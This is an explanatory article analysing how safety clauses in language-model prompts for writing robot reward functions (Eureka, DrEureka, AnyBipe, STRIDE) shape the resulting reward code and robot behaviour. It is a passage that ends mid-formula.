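# Safety and physical-realism clauses in prompts for automatically written robot rewards

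## How a language model writes a robot's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a program called the reward function gives each moment a numerical score, and training shifts the robot towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers used to write the reward function by hand, but since 2023 large language models have been able to write it from a short description of the task. Some prompts for writing reward functions include a safety clause, which asks for safe, smooth or physically realistic movement in addition to the task. They include it because the robot learns in simulation but then has to work in the real world.

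### A robot that has to run at 2 m/s

The Unitree Go1 is a small commercial four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Suppose it has to learn to run forward at 2 metres per second, without anyone specifying how its legs should move. Many times a second, a neural network called the policy takes in sensor readings (joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity) and a short history of earlier readings and commands, and outputs a target angle for every joint. At first these commands are close to random and the robot falls over. A learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt lasting several seconds.

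Doing this on the physical robot would be slow and would break it, so training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move in response to given commands. Current simulators run thousands of copies of the robot at once on graphics processors.

What does a reward for this task look like? Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, a system for carrying automatically written rewards over to real robots, print a hand-written one for comparison. It is a sum of twelve parts. The part for forward speed is

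0.02 · exp(−(v − v*)² / 0.25)

where v is the robot's speed and v* the target. With a target of 2 m/s, a robot at exactly 2 m/s earns the full 0.02 per time step and a robot at 1.5 m/s earns 37% of that. A robot standing still earns about a ten-millionth of it, so a beginner gets practically no hint that moving forward is a good idea. That fits what Ma and colleagues observed: the hand-written reward made little progress unless the target speed started low and rose during training.

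Nine of the other parts are penalty terms, which lower the reward when the robot bounces, tilts, collides with something, uses high torque (the turning force of the motors) or has a high action rate, meaning a large change in commands from one time step to the next. Training raises only the sum of the parts, so the robot can incur a penalty with a small weight and still get a high total reward.

Comparing two reward functions takes a separate yardstick, since each has its own scale and a reward that paid out 1 for anything at all would look perfect by its own lights. The yardstick is the task score, F. For the running Go1 it is exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25), added up over the episode. Speed is the only thing in it. The distinction between the reward a learner maximises and the score its designer cares about goes back to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative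 Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automatic reward writing. In its notation, the designer looks for the reward R that maximises

E[F(A_M(R))]

which is easiest to take from the inside out. Training A in the environment M turns the reward R into a policy, F scores that policy, and E averages over the luck of training. Every evaluation of R therefore costs a whole training run.

### The Eureka search

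Designing rewards by hand is tedious. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own results sub-optimal. Eureka instead used a language model, GPT-4, to do the trial and error.

1. The model receives a task description, often one sentence ("To make the humanoid run as fast as possible"), together with the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available quantities, such as positions, speeds and joint forces. The prompt leaves out any reward code that came with the environment.
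2. The model writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another. Some crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The system trains one policy on each working reward, with the same algorithm and the same settings throughout.
4. It computes the task score of each policy and keeps the reward behind the best one.
5. It sends that reward back to the model with a summary of the training run: the task score and the value of every component of the reward, at regular intervals from start to finish. Some fixed advice goes along with the numbers. If the score stays near zero, the model should rewrite everything. If a component hardly changes during training, the model may rescale it, rewrite it or discard it. Then the model writes 16 new rewards and the loop starts again.

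Each search has five rounds of 16 candidates, so it takes up to 80 training runs, and Eureka ran five searches per task. The model's prompt keeps only the winner of the latest round and its statistics. The round's other 15 candidates are discarded, along with any good features they had.

One reward from the model is not enough, because rewards written from the same prompt can differ widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a Eureka run, with eight candidates instead of 16, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. In a single round, all eight rewards were valid code, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

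The feedback in step 5 also matters. In an example from the DrEureka paper, the Go1 balances on a yoga ball, and the task score counts the time steps it stays up. The first reward gave points for height and for keeping the feet near the top of the ball, and subtracted a little for abrupt commands. After receiving the statistics, the model raised the weight of the penalty for abrupt commands from 0.1 to 0.5, made the all-or-nothing height term rise smoothly, and doubled it. The task score, averaged over training, went from 116 to 408.

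Eureka's original results explain why the method spread. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Without the component statistics, scores on one of the two task collections fell by 28.6% on average. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that models write for physical machines, describe Eureka's loop as the one most later work inherits. Better versions now exist. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on equal training budgets, and a successor named REvolve, which maintains a population of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The study's own method, assembled from simple parts, then outperformed REvolve. The same comparison found diminishing returns from extra rounds,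 probably because later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. The terms the model includes in its first rewards therefore matter a lot.

### What the simulator leaves out

A policy that scores well in simulation may still behave differently on the robot and fail, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to many simplifications in simulators. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque exactly and instantly. Real motors lag, and their gears have play. Battery voltage drops under load, which reduces torque just when the robot accelerates hard. Parts wear, and protective electronics cap the current. Training barely captures heating, because motors warm up over tens of minutes while an episode lasts seconds. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas,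 Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Unitree Go2 carrying a 5 kg load under a learned policy reached thermal shutdown after walking for 19 minutes.

No simulator will ever match the real world exactly, but it doesn't have to. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between simulation and reality from the performance a given policy loses when it moves from one to the other, and only the loss has to be small. Domain randomization aims to keep this loss small by varying friction, mass, motor strength and other physical parameters from one simulated robot to the next during training. The policy has to cope with all these variations, so with luck it will also cope with the real world.

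Randomization does not discourage behaviour that the reward does not penalize in any variation. Torque in a simulator causes no wear on hardware. Unless the reward includes terms that penalize these behaviours, a policy loses nothing by driving the motors to their limits at every step or dragging a hip along the ground, as long as the robot reaches 2 m/s.

The search makes this worse because it picks winners by task score. In an invented example, a candidate reward with a torque penalty yields a gentle run at 1.8 m/s, and one without it yields a violent run at 1.95 m/s. By the formula for F, the gentle run scores 0.85 per time step and the violent one 0.99, so the reward without the penalty wins the round and all 16 rewards of the next round are based on it. Ma and colleagues identify this problem in plain Eureka, where overexerted motors and unnatural movement can often raise the simulated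 score, so the search comes to favour rewards that lack safety terms.

This is only a tendency. Some penalties also help in simulation, since a robot that jerks about also falls over, and the ranking then favors keeping them. The yoga ball task is an example. Dividing the logged penalty by its weight and by the length of the episode gives the average abruptness per step. By the end of training, this was about two fifths lower under the second reward than under the first, even though the robot stayed up far longer. The height term changed in the same revision, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the penalty. The penalties most at risk of being dropped are those for harms that have no consequence in simulation, such as a hot motor.

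### DrEureka's change to the prompt

One fix is to add penalties by hand after the search. Aljalbout and colleagues note that penalties on large commands and on action rate are common practice in robotics. Ma and colleagues object that this brings back the manual work, and that a penalty added afterwards doesn't account for the terms already in the reward. If the penalty's weight is too large, the robot becomes so cautious that it hardly does the task.

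DrEureka puts the request into the prompt. Where Eureka computes

Eureka(M, l_task)

with M the environment code and l_task the task description, DrEureka computes

Eureka(M, l_task + l_safety)

The plus sign joins two pieces of text. The added piece, l_safety, is the safety clause, which asks for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the particular movement. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that a model that writes the task terms and the penalties together will balance them against each other. Their Go1 did walk with the clause and fell at the starting line without it.

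The clause affects which rewards the model proposes. The rest of the loop and F stay the same, so the choice among those rewards still depends only on speed.

The language model writes the reward function in the first of three stages. This stage also produces an initial policy, trained with the simulator's default physics and no randomization.

The second stage tests the initial policy under different physical conditions. The system changes one physical parameter at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and runs the policy without further training. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a fixed success criterion become the bounds for that parameter. These bounds depend on the reward used to train the policy, and so indirectly on the safety clause. When Ma and colleagues withheld the bounds, 15 of 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot.

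In the third stage the language model receives the bounds and a description of the task. It decides which parameters to randomize and over what range, usually a narrower one, and gives a reason for each choice. It kept the bounciness of surfaces low, for instance, because running involves little bouncing. One of its sets of ranges for the Go1 contained these values:

| Parameter | Values tried in stage two | Feasible for the initial policy | Range chosen by the model |
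|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness (restitution) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (factor) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The model produces 16 such sets, and the system trains new policies on each, using the reward from the first stage. Each policy trains under its own version of physics, so their simulated task scores are not comparable and are of little use for choosing the best policy. Ma and colleagues therefore tried the policies from all 16 sets on the real robot.

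## What a safety clause says

For the running task, DrEureka adds a safety clause of three sentences, about sixty words, to the task description. Ma and colleagues print the prompt with and without the clause, so comparing the two shows what was added. Without it, the prompt has one sentence about the task, which is to make the Go1 run forward at exactly 2.0 m/s. The clause requires the policy to be "as steady and stable as possible with minimal action rate" because it will have to work in the real world. The torso should stay level and near a height of 0.34 m, and the legs should move smoothly and keep away from the ends of their joints' range.

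Each task has its own clause. In the cube task, the LEAP Hand, a cheap robot hand with three fingers and a thumb, has to turn a cube in its palm as many times as it can without information about the cube's position. The prompt again mentions the real world, and asks for smooth, steady movement and a penalty when the fingers stray far from their starting position. It also says that, "for safety", the cube should rotate at around 0.25 radians per second, although faster is fine.

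The yoga ball prompt is more general. It instructs the model to "prioritize safety, robustness, and feasibility over performance" and to penalize unsafe or infeasible actions, as well as jittery or fast actions "that may burn out the motors". The model should give these penalties small weights, and any torque term a weight near 0.00001.

The cube and ball prompts are printed only with the clause, so separating it from the task is a matter of judgement. Not dropping the cube looks like part of the task, as does keeping the Go1's torso at least two ball radii off the ground, which means above the top of the ball.

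### What the wording leaves open

A reward function is code, so every request must be translated into a variable, a formula and a weight. The DrEureka clauses mix five kinds of wording, which differ greatly in how much of that translation they specify.

All three prompts state that the policy will run on a real robot. Without further detail, the model has to work out from general knowledge which behaviours a simulator tolerates but a real robot does not. The environment code is little help because it defines what the simulator computes but doesn't list what the simulator leaves out.

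A priority such as safety over performance ranks the two goals but doesn't specify how much performance to give up for a given gain in safety. The model has to set that tradeoff through the reward weights. The ball prompt prioritizes safety but also includes an instruction to keep penalty weights small. The two are compatible, since a small weight on a large quantity can still produce a heavy penalty, but the model has to infer this.

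A clause that names a behaviour to penalize leaves fewer choices open. "Minimal action rate" practically identifies the variable, because the simulator stores both the current and the previous command, whereas a request to penalize "unsafe or infeasible" actions doesn't identify one. The formula and the weight remain open, and reasonable choices can differ widely, as hand-written rewards show. For a change in commands of size 1, the hand-written Go1 reward subtracts 0.0002, which is 1% of the reward for running at exactly the right speed. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which also trains four-legged robots to walk, subtracts 1.5, or 30% of the maximum of its speed term. The comparison is rough, since the two controllers may scale their commands differently.

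A numerical target doesn't specify how heavily to penalize deviations from it. In the hand-written Go1 reward, the height penalty is 0.6 times the squared error in metres, so a torso 5 cm too low lowers the reward by 0.0015 per time step, or 7.5% of the full speed term. A model given only the target height of 0.34 m could write a penalty that takes away half the reward for the same error, or almost none of it.

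The hint about torque gives a weight but no formula, and the size of the penalty depends on both. Suppose all twelve joints of the Go1 each exert 20 newton-metres. With a weight of 0.00001, a penalty on the summed torques is 0.0024 per step, while a penalty on the summed squares is 0.048, twenty times as much. There is also no standard weight. The hand-written reward for the LEAP Hand puts a weight of 0.1 on squared torque, and the one for the Go1 uses 0.000002. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses different weights on the same robot, with 0.003 for a general torque penalty and 0.0000006 for separate penalties on the ankles and upper body.

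### Posture, speed and simulator errors

Only part of this is about safety. Joint limits and burnt-out motors are clearly safety concerns, and "unsafe" actions are too, though the term is vague. Much of the rest describes how the movement should look or works around a quirk of the simulator.

The rotation speed in the cube prompt is the clearest case. At 0.25 radians per second, one full turn takes about 25 seconds. The prompt presents this as a safety matter, but Ma and colleagues say they limited the speed because inaccuracies in the simulator produce extreme angular velocity readings. Without a cap, a policy could collect reward from faulty readings. The task score and the human-written reward for this hand have the same cap. On the real hand, the best policy turned the cube by an average of 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, nearly twice the suggested speed. Ma and colleagues count that as a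 success, which they would be unlikely to do if 0.25 were a safety limit.

The torque hint has a similar origin. In the ball task, the simulator's torques come from a neural network trained on a real robot's logs to predict torque from joint commands, so the reward-writing model has no formula for estimating how large the torques will be. The hint, which is unrelated to how much torque a motor can withstand, makes up for this by keeping the torque term from outweighing the rest of the reward.

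The torso height target concerns posture, which does affect whether a policy works on the real robot. Ma and colleagues credit the wording about a steady torso and smooth movement with producing natural gaits. But a robot can meet a torso height target and still move badly. *PhySA* (2026), which separates aesthetic from physical rewards for walking humanoids, examines policies trained on Eureka's rewards. Over 150 simulated episodes, the humanoid kept its torso at the normal standing height of about 1.40 m but moved less than 3 mm from its starting point while its legs oscillated in place. Its joint accelerations were about 46% rougher than those of PhySA's own policy, which did walk.

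The running clause also has gaps. The hand-written Go1 reward has nine penalties, and the clause explicitly mentions the subjects of four: height, tilt, joint limits and action rate. "Steady" and "smoothly" arguably cover three more, for bouncing, rocking and joint acceleration. The clause omits collisions and torque. Omitting torque is odd, because Ma and colleagues give a torque penalty as their example of a safety term that plain Eureka tends to lose.

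All these details had to come from people who knew the robot and the simulator. They had to know that a Go1 should carry its torso at about 0.34 m, that the simulated cube speeds were unreliable, and that the torque values would be large. DrEureka saves its users from writing and tuning penalty code, but they still do part of the work by hand when they write new English sentences for each task.

### AnyBipe's restrictions and STRIDE's sprinter

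*AnyBipe* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes rewards for two-legged robots, trains policies on them and puts the best policies on the robot. Its prompt also mentions deployment in reality. The main safety wording is in a section called "coding restrictions", which contains what the paper calls negative prompts. These are instructions about what the reward must not allow, and they cover contact forces, joint limits and torque.

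These restrictions are closer to code than DrEureka's clauses. Yao and colleagues supply a table of the simulator's variables, including motor torque, torque limits and foot height, mainly so that the model doesn't invent variables. The table also gives the model the robot's torque limit, so "Do not exceed the torque limit" becomes a comparison between two known quantities, with only the size of the penalty left to choose.

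Contact force is harder because there is often no ready-made limit for how hard a foot may strike the ground. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) uses a hand-written penalty that starts at 1,100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 112 kg person, and grows with the square of the excess. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* has no threshold and penalizes the squared force on every foot with a tiny coefficient, so even standing still incurs a small penalty. Both formulas would satisfy a request to keep contact forces low, but they reward rather different ways of walking.

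AnyBipe's safety wording also changes during the search. After each round, the system tests the best policies in simulation against a list of safety criteria and names the failed criteria in the next prompt. In an example from Yao and colleagues, one candidate violates the torque limits, and the model's response proposes a penalty for this.

*STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has the simpler aim of making a simulated humanoid sprint, and its instructions for writing the reward never mention a real robot. The general part of the prompt suggests maximizing forward speed "while minimizing energy consumption and maintaining stability". Here low energy use is a mark of good running rather than a way to protect hardware. Minimizing it may still protect the motors, depending on how the model calculates energy. If the model multiplies torque by joint speed, the reward won't penalize a motor that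 holds up a heavy load without turning, even though that motor draws current and heats up.

The rest of STRIDE's prompt contains many numbers describing how Usain Bolt runs. The knee should bend by 90 to 120 degrees as the leg swings forward, steps should be 2.5 to 3 metres long, and the torso should lean forward by 20 to 25 degrees. DrEureka's running clause instead specifies a level torso. Both torso positions are specific to a particular style of running on a particular body, not general safety requirements, and in STRIDE that style is the task itself.

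The following table sorts the main items by wording and by purpose.

| Item | Prompt | Kind of wording | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal action rate | DrEureka, running | Named behaviour | Smooth movement on the real robot |
| Avoid joint limits | DrEureka, running | Named behaviour | Protecting hardware |
| Torso near 0.34 m | DrEureka, running | Numerical target | Posture |
| Fingers near their starting position | DrEureka, cube | Named behaviour | Posture |
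| Rotation near 0.25 rad/s | DrEureka, cube | Numerical target | Working around simulator errors |
| Safety over performance | DrEureka, ball | Priority | Safety in general |
| No jittery or fast actions | DrEureka, ball | Named behaviour | Protecting motors |
| Torque weight near 0.00001 | DrEureka, ball | Hint on weights | Keeping the reward in balance |
| Contact force, joint limits, torque | AnyBipe | Named behaviour, partly with known limits | Protecting hardware |
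| Low energy use | STRIDE | Named behaviour | Efficient running |
| Torso leaning 20 to 25 degrees | STRIDE | Numerical target | Running style |

Several other recent systems rely less on requests of this kind. *E-SDS* (2025) gives the model terrain statistics computed from the robot's sensors, which steers the reward code towards terms that use height scans and laser measurements. These statistics are information rather than a request, much like AnyBipe's table of variables. GROVE, by Cui, Liu and colleagues, combines constraints from a language model with a vision-language model's score for how well the movement fits the instruction, so natural movement depends less on anyone describing it in joint angles.

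*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses recordings of expert movement to set the numbers in its conditions. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the conditions in a formal language for statements about time but leave the values blank, for instance that the torso always stays above some height h. The recordings then determine h, and the system discards any condition that the experts regularly violate. If good recordings exist, nobody has to guess a figure such as 0.34 m. So far the resulting policies have run only in simulation. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the test for whether a real robot has succeeded, and safety depends on enforced limits on the robot's position and movement. If the robot crosses a limit, the attempt fails immediately.

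### Similar instructions that are not safety clauses

Penalties that engineers add by hand often cover the same subjects as a safety clause. *SLAC* (2025) penalizes large commands, abrupt changes of command, collisions and excessive force. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) uses one reward for simulation results and a smoother one, with a penalty of 0.5 times the change in commands, for policies that will fly on a real machine. With these penalties, a person has already chosen the variable, the formula and the weight, so a language model has nothing to interpret.

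SLAC also bears on Ma and colleagues' objection that penalties added afterwards are chosen without regard to the rest of the reward. It successfully used the same four penalties for every task and environment, but in a favourable setting. SLAC first trains a general repertoire of movements in simulation and applies the penalties only in that stage, so they had to be balanced against one exploration reward rather than a new reward for each task. The objection may still hold for a system like Eureka, whose task terms change from one candidate to the next.

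The instructions for DrEureka's third stage, where the model chooses the domain randomization, are easier to mistake for a safety clause because they share some of the same words. In them, the Go1's task is to run at 2.0 m/s "while remaining steady and safe in the real world". These words cannot change the reward, which is already finished by then. Ma and colleagues also put some of their most specific knowledge of the real world in this stage's instructions, including that the simulated yoga ball is rigid while the real one is hollow and bouncy, and that the real cube weighs 0.046 kg. The reward prompts contain neither fact.

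The words "steady and safe" had little effect on their own. In one test, Ma and colleagues kept them in the prompt but withheld the bounds from the second stage. The reward still came from a prompt with the safety clause, but the resulting policies often tripped the robot's motor protection immediately.

Safety instructions also go to language models that plan a robot's actions or write its controller, and they can have a large measured effect there. *LAD-VF* (2025) automatically rewrites a planning model's prompt, using feedback from formal checks of its plans. After the rewriting, safety scores in three robot settings rose from 0.45 to 0.90, from 0.43 to 0.88, and from 0.60 to 0.85. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), the planner has to stack blocks under a rule about the order of two steps. On a real arm, the sequence that broke the rule ended in a collision, while the planner's sequence did not.

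These results are poor evidence about safety clauses in reward prompts. Anyone can check the order of two steps in a plan before the arm moves, but a reward function contains no movements to check. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), in which the model revises the robot's controller code directly, notes that each of its revisions needs only one trial, whereas each call to the model in a Eureka-style search leads to thousands of training updates. Even if the model follows a safety clause exactly, those updates can still produce a robot that moves jerkily.

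## What the clause changes in the reward code

Anyone can read a finished reward function line by line and check what the model made of the safety clause. For the running task, Ma and colleagues print the final reward of a search with the clause and the final reward of a search without it. GPT-4 wrote both. The reward written without the clause, here the plain reward, is a sum:

exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 · d − 0.25 · ω

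In this formula v is the forward speed in metres per second, d is the action rate, and ω is how fast the torso rotates, in radians per second. The reward written with the clause, here the clause reward, is a product:

exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5 · |h − 0.34|) · exp(−5 · e) · L · exp(−0.1 · d)

The torso height h is in metres. The tilt error e is 0 when the torso is level and 0.3 when it leans by 17 degrees. L is 1 when all twelve joints are inside their limits and 0 otherwise.

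The clause asks for "minimal action rate", but the plain reward already penalizes action rate, although its prompt didn't ask for smoothness. Ma and colleagues describe this penalty as a generic smoothing term that does not rule out awkward movement. The clause reward adds terms for torso height, tilt and joint limits, and drops the penalty on rotation.

It is unclear whether the clause made the smoothness term stronger. The clause reward's code measures the change in commands, d, as the length of the vector of changes. If the plain reward measures d the same way, the clause reward is more lenient. A change of length 1 lowers the plain reward by 0.25, a quarter of its maximum, and the clause reward by 10%. A change of length 5 lowers the plain reward by 1.25, more than its whole speed term, and the clause reward by 39%. But the plain reward appears only as a formula with a pair of bars, and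 in the ball task the same bars stand for an average over the joints. If they mean an average here too, a change of length 1, spread evenly over twelve joints, lowers the plain reward by only 0.07, and the clause reward is slightly stricter.

### Two robots at the same speed

The difference in the posture terms is much easier to see. Suppose two robots run at 1.9 m/s, both with an action rate of 1 and a torso that rotates at 0.5 radians per second. One holds its torso level and at the right height, while the other's torso is 10 cm too low and leans 17 degrees.

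| | Upright robot | Low, leaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward: speed | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Plain reward: action rate | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Plain reward: rotation | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| **Plain reward: total** | **0.62** | **0.62** |
| Clause reward: speed | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Clause reward: height | 1 | 0.607 |
| Clause reward: tilt | 1 | 0.223 |
| Clause reward: joint limits | 1 | 1 |
| Clause reward: action rate | 0.905 | 0.905 |
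| **Clause reward: product** | **0.82** | **0.11** |

The plain reward is the same for both robots because it doesn't include height or tilt. Its rotation penalty applies while a torso is toppling, but not once the robot has settled into a crouch. Training on this reward favours the upright robot only if good posture makes it faster or smoother. Upright posture evidently didn't do so in simulation, since the resulting policy ran with its hip and three feet dragging along the ground.

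The hand-written reward is in between. It subtracts about 0.015 per time step for the same two posture faults, which is three quarters of its maximum reward for speed.

In other cases, only the plain reward differs between two robots. Suppose two upright robots move at 1.9 m/s, one with the same slow rotation as before and the other with its torso twisting left and right at 2 radians per second. The plain reward is 0.62 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The clause reward is 0.82 for both, because turning about the vertical axis does not change the direction in which the robot senses gravity. The clause includes a request for steadiness, but the code for that request covers only height and tilt.

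### Why the product matters

When the reward is a sum, each term contributes the same amount regardless of the others, so good speed can offset bad posture. A product prevents this because a low factor scales down the whole reward. The low robot's height and tilt factors multiply to 0.14, so it can earn at most 0.14, even at exactly 2 m/s with perfectly smooth commands.

If the clause reward averaged its five factors instead of multiplying them, the upright robot would get 0.96 and the low one 0.73. Crouching would then reduce the reward by a quarter instead of seven eighths.

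Multiplying factors in this way also makes fixing the worst one the most rewarding improvement. Speeding up from 1.5 to 1.9 m/s gains the upright robot 0.27 per step but the low robot only 0.04. Fixing the low robot's posture at 1.9 m/s would gain it 0.71.

Taking the logarithm turns the product back into a sum and reveals the exchange rates that the model chose. While all joints are inside their limits,

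ln R = −|v − 2| − 5 · |h − 0.34| − 5 · e − 0.1 · d

A height error of 1 cm therefore lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.05 m/s, so crouching by 10 cm raises the reward only if it brings the robot more than 0.5 m/s closer to its target speed. The clause specified the 0.34 but not the weight of 5. With that weight, a torso 5 cm too low reduces the entire reward by 22%, far more than the same error reduces the hand-written reward.

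L comes closest to a ban, since a single joint outside its range removes all the reward the robot would have earned at that time step. The penalty is the same whether the joint is barely or far outside, so the factor does not reward moving back toward the range. The legs were supposed to *avoid* the limits under the clause, but L does not penalize a joint that stays just inside them. The hand-written penalty also starts only at the limit, but it grows with the distance beyond it.

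A product of factors between 0 and 1 has the practical advantage that it can never be negative. The plain reward is −0.13 for a robot moving at 1.9 m/s with an action rate of 3 and a rotation of 1.5 radians per second. If a fall ends the episode, a robot in that state gets more total reward by falling soon than by carrying on.

The drawback of the clause reward is that it nearly vanishes when the robot has several faults at once. A robot that lies still, 24 cm too low and leaning by 60 degrees, gets about 0.0003 per step, so a policy that starts from there has very little signal to learn from. Policies trained on this reward still learned to run.

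The running reward is a good example of what Ma and colleagues hoped to gain by putting safety into the prompt, since the model wrote all the terms together and made them interact. But multiplying the terms also makes safety much easier to add afterwards. A subtracted penalty has to match the scale of the reward, while a posture factor of 0.14 removes 86% of any positive reward, whatever its scale. An engineer could attach such a factor to a finished reward by hand, provided the reward is never negative. The plain reward would need shifting upwards first, because multiplying a negative reward by 0.14 brings it closer to zero, which favours the crouching robot.

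### Which differences come from the clause

Each version of the running prompt has one printed reward, the best from its own search. Rewards written from the same prompt vary a lot, so some of the differences between the printed rewards may be due to chance.

The posture terms almost certainly come from the clause. Both the clause and the code contain the number 0.34. The clause also describes the torso's orientation with the slightly odd phrase "perpendicular to gravity", which a comment in the code repeats. The phrase is ambiguous, but the model correctly interpreted it as a level torso.

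But nothing in the clause calls for multiplying the reward terms. The reward for the cube task, also written with a safety clause, is a sum. So is the ball reward, but there the simulator's own code adds up the terms, so the model could not have chosen a product. Products also appear in rewards written without any safety wording. The original Eureka paper by Ma and colleagues includes a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object, which multiplies a factor for the object's orientation by a factor for the fingertips' distance from it. The multiplication that makes bad posture reduce the reward so much in the running task may therefore well have arisen by chance.

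The speed term differs as well. The plain reward is nearly flat around the 2.0 m/s target, so a robot at 1.9 m/s gets 99.5% of the maximum for speed. The clause reward peaks sharply at the target, and the same robot gets 90.5%. Both prompts specified exactly that target, so the clause doesn't explain this difference either.

### Requests missing from the running reward

The nine penalties in the hand-written Go1 reward make a convenient checklist.

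| Hand-written penalty | Mentioned in the clause | In the clause reward | In the plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tilt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Action rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bouncing | Implied at most | No | No |
| Rocking | Implied at most | No | Yes |
| Joint acceleration | Implied at most | No | No |
| Collisions | No | No | No |
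| Torque | No | No | No |

The clause reward covers the four subjects that the clause names and none of the other five. The vaguer words "steady" and "smoothly" added no terms beyond those the more specific requests already called for. A single reward can't establish a rule, but this one suggests that the code will lack whatever the writer of the clause leaves out.

The missing terms are large in the hand-written reward. A collision subtracts 0.02 per time step, which cancels the full reward for speed. If every joint exerts 20 newton-metres, the torque penalty cancels nearly half of the speed reward.

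The posture factors partly make up for the missing collision penalty, since a robot with its torso level at 0.34 m is not scraping it along the floor, but the robot can still hit something with a leg.

Torque has no such substitute. The Go1's controller computes torque mainly by multiplying the difference between a joint's target and actual angles by 20. If a load holds a joint half a radian from its target, the motor exerts a steady 10 newton-metres. While the command stays the same, the action rate is zero and the effort doesn't affect the clause reward.

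### The cube and the ball

In the cube task, a request that the clause makes outright is missing from the code. The prompt asks for a smooth and steady policy, but the final reward has no term for action rate, joint speed or torque. It pays for rotation and subtracts three penalties:

- 3 times the speed at which the cube slides
- 0.2 times the distance of the joint angles from their starting position
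- 5 if the cube falls

According to a comment in the code, the sliding penalty is meant to keep the cube steady, which the prompt also asked for separately. A steady cube doesn't guarantee a steady hand, and neither does the finger penalty, because it depends on how far the fingers are from their starting angles, not on how they move. When all 16 joints are 0.05 radians off, the penalty is 0.04 per step, whether the fingers are trembling or still. By comparison, the reward for rotation can exceed 1.

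The hand-written cube reward has two effort penalties, one on squared torque and one on the motors' mechanical work, so the simulator can evidently compute both. The model's prompt may not have included this information, because Eureka supplies only the part of the environment code that produces the policy's observations, which in this task are joint angles and their history. If DrEureka trimmed the code in the same way, the model might have been unable to write a torque penalty. It could still have encouraged smooth motion by penalizing changes in joint angle.

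The constants at the top of the code also include a coefficient of −2.5 for an angular velocity penalty, but no later line uses it. Next to it is a cap of 2.5 on the rotation reward, which the reward can never reach because its formula levels off at 1.25. Both may be remnants of an earlier version. Someone who reviewed the code by skimming its constants would wrongly conclude that it penalizes angular velocity as a safeguard.

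Ma and colleagues write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning the cube faster than the suggested 0.25 radians per second, but the printed code does reward it. The rotation term is 0.25 at 0.25 radians per second and 0.78 at 1 radian per second, and it keeps rising towards 1.25. The prompt allowed faster rotation, but this formula defeats the purpose of suggesting a speed, because a faulty speed reading from the simulator can raise the rotation term to up to five times its value at the suggested speed.

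The ball reward follows its clause more closely. It subtracts the average change in commands, which addresses the request about jittery actions, and 0.3 times the average size of the commands, presumably in response to the phrase "unsafe or infeasible". It leaves out torque, which the prompt had made optional. The commands are target angles, so penalizing them protects the motors only indirectly.

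The prompt also included an instruction to keep the penalty weights small. The final weights of 1 and 0.3 don't look small beside the weights of 1.5 for height and 2 for keeping the feet near the top of the ball, and the penalties have even more influence in practice because the positive terms barely change while the robot stays up. Once the torso is above the required height, rising another 30 cm increases the height term by only 4%. Feet 30 cm from the top of the ball still earn 94% of the maximum for their position. Differences in score between ways of balancing therefore come almost entirely from the two penalties on commands. This fits the instruction to put safety before performance, whether or not the effect was intended.

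### Penalties that models add unasked

Eureka also added penalties that its prompts did not request, like the smoothness term in the plain running reward. Ma and colleagues' prompts asked for the most effective reward possible and mentioned neither safety nor hardware. In one search, for a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, the feedback after the second round showed that a posture term hardly changed during training. The model rescaled this term, which it had added unprompted, and also added an unrequested penalty on the size of the commands "to minimize the energy consumption".

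The penalty is substantial. It equals exp(‖a‖ / 5), where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector of 21 commands, and it rises from 1 when all commands are zero to 2.5 when every command has size 1. The speed term in the same reward rises by the same amount when the humanoid goes from a standstill to 4.6 m/s.

An unrequested penalty may also fail to do what its name promises. For a robot hand that turns an object, the model added a penalty on high angular velocity, meant to encourage stable spinning. Below 5 radians per second the penalty is zero. Above that, it is

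exp(−10 · (ω − 5))

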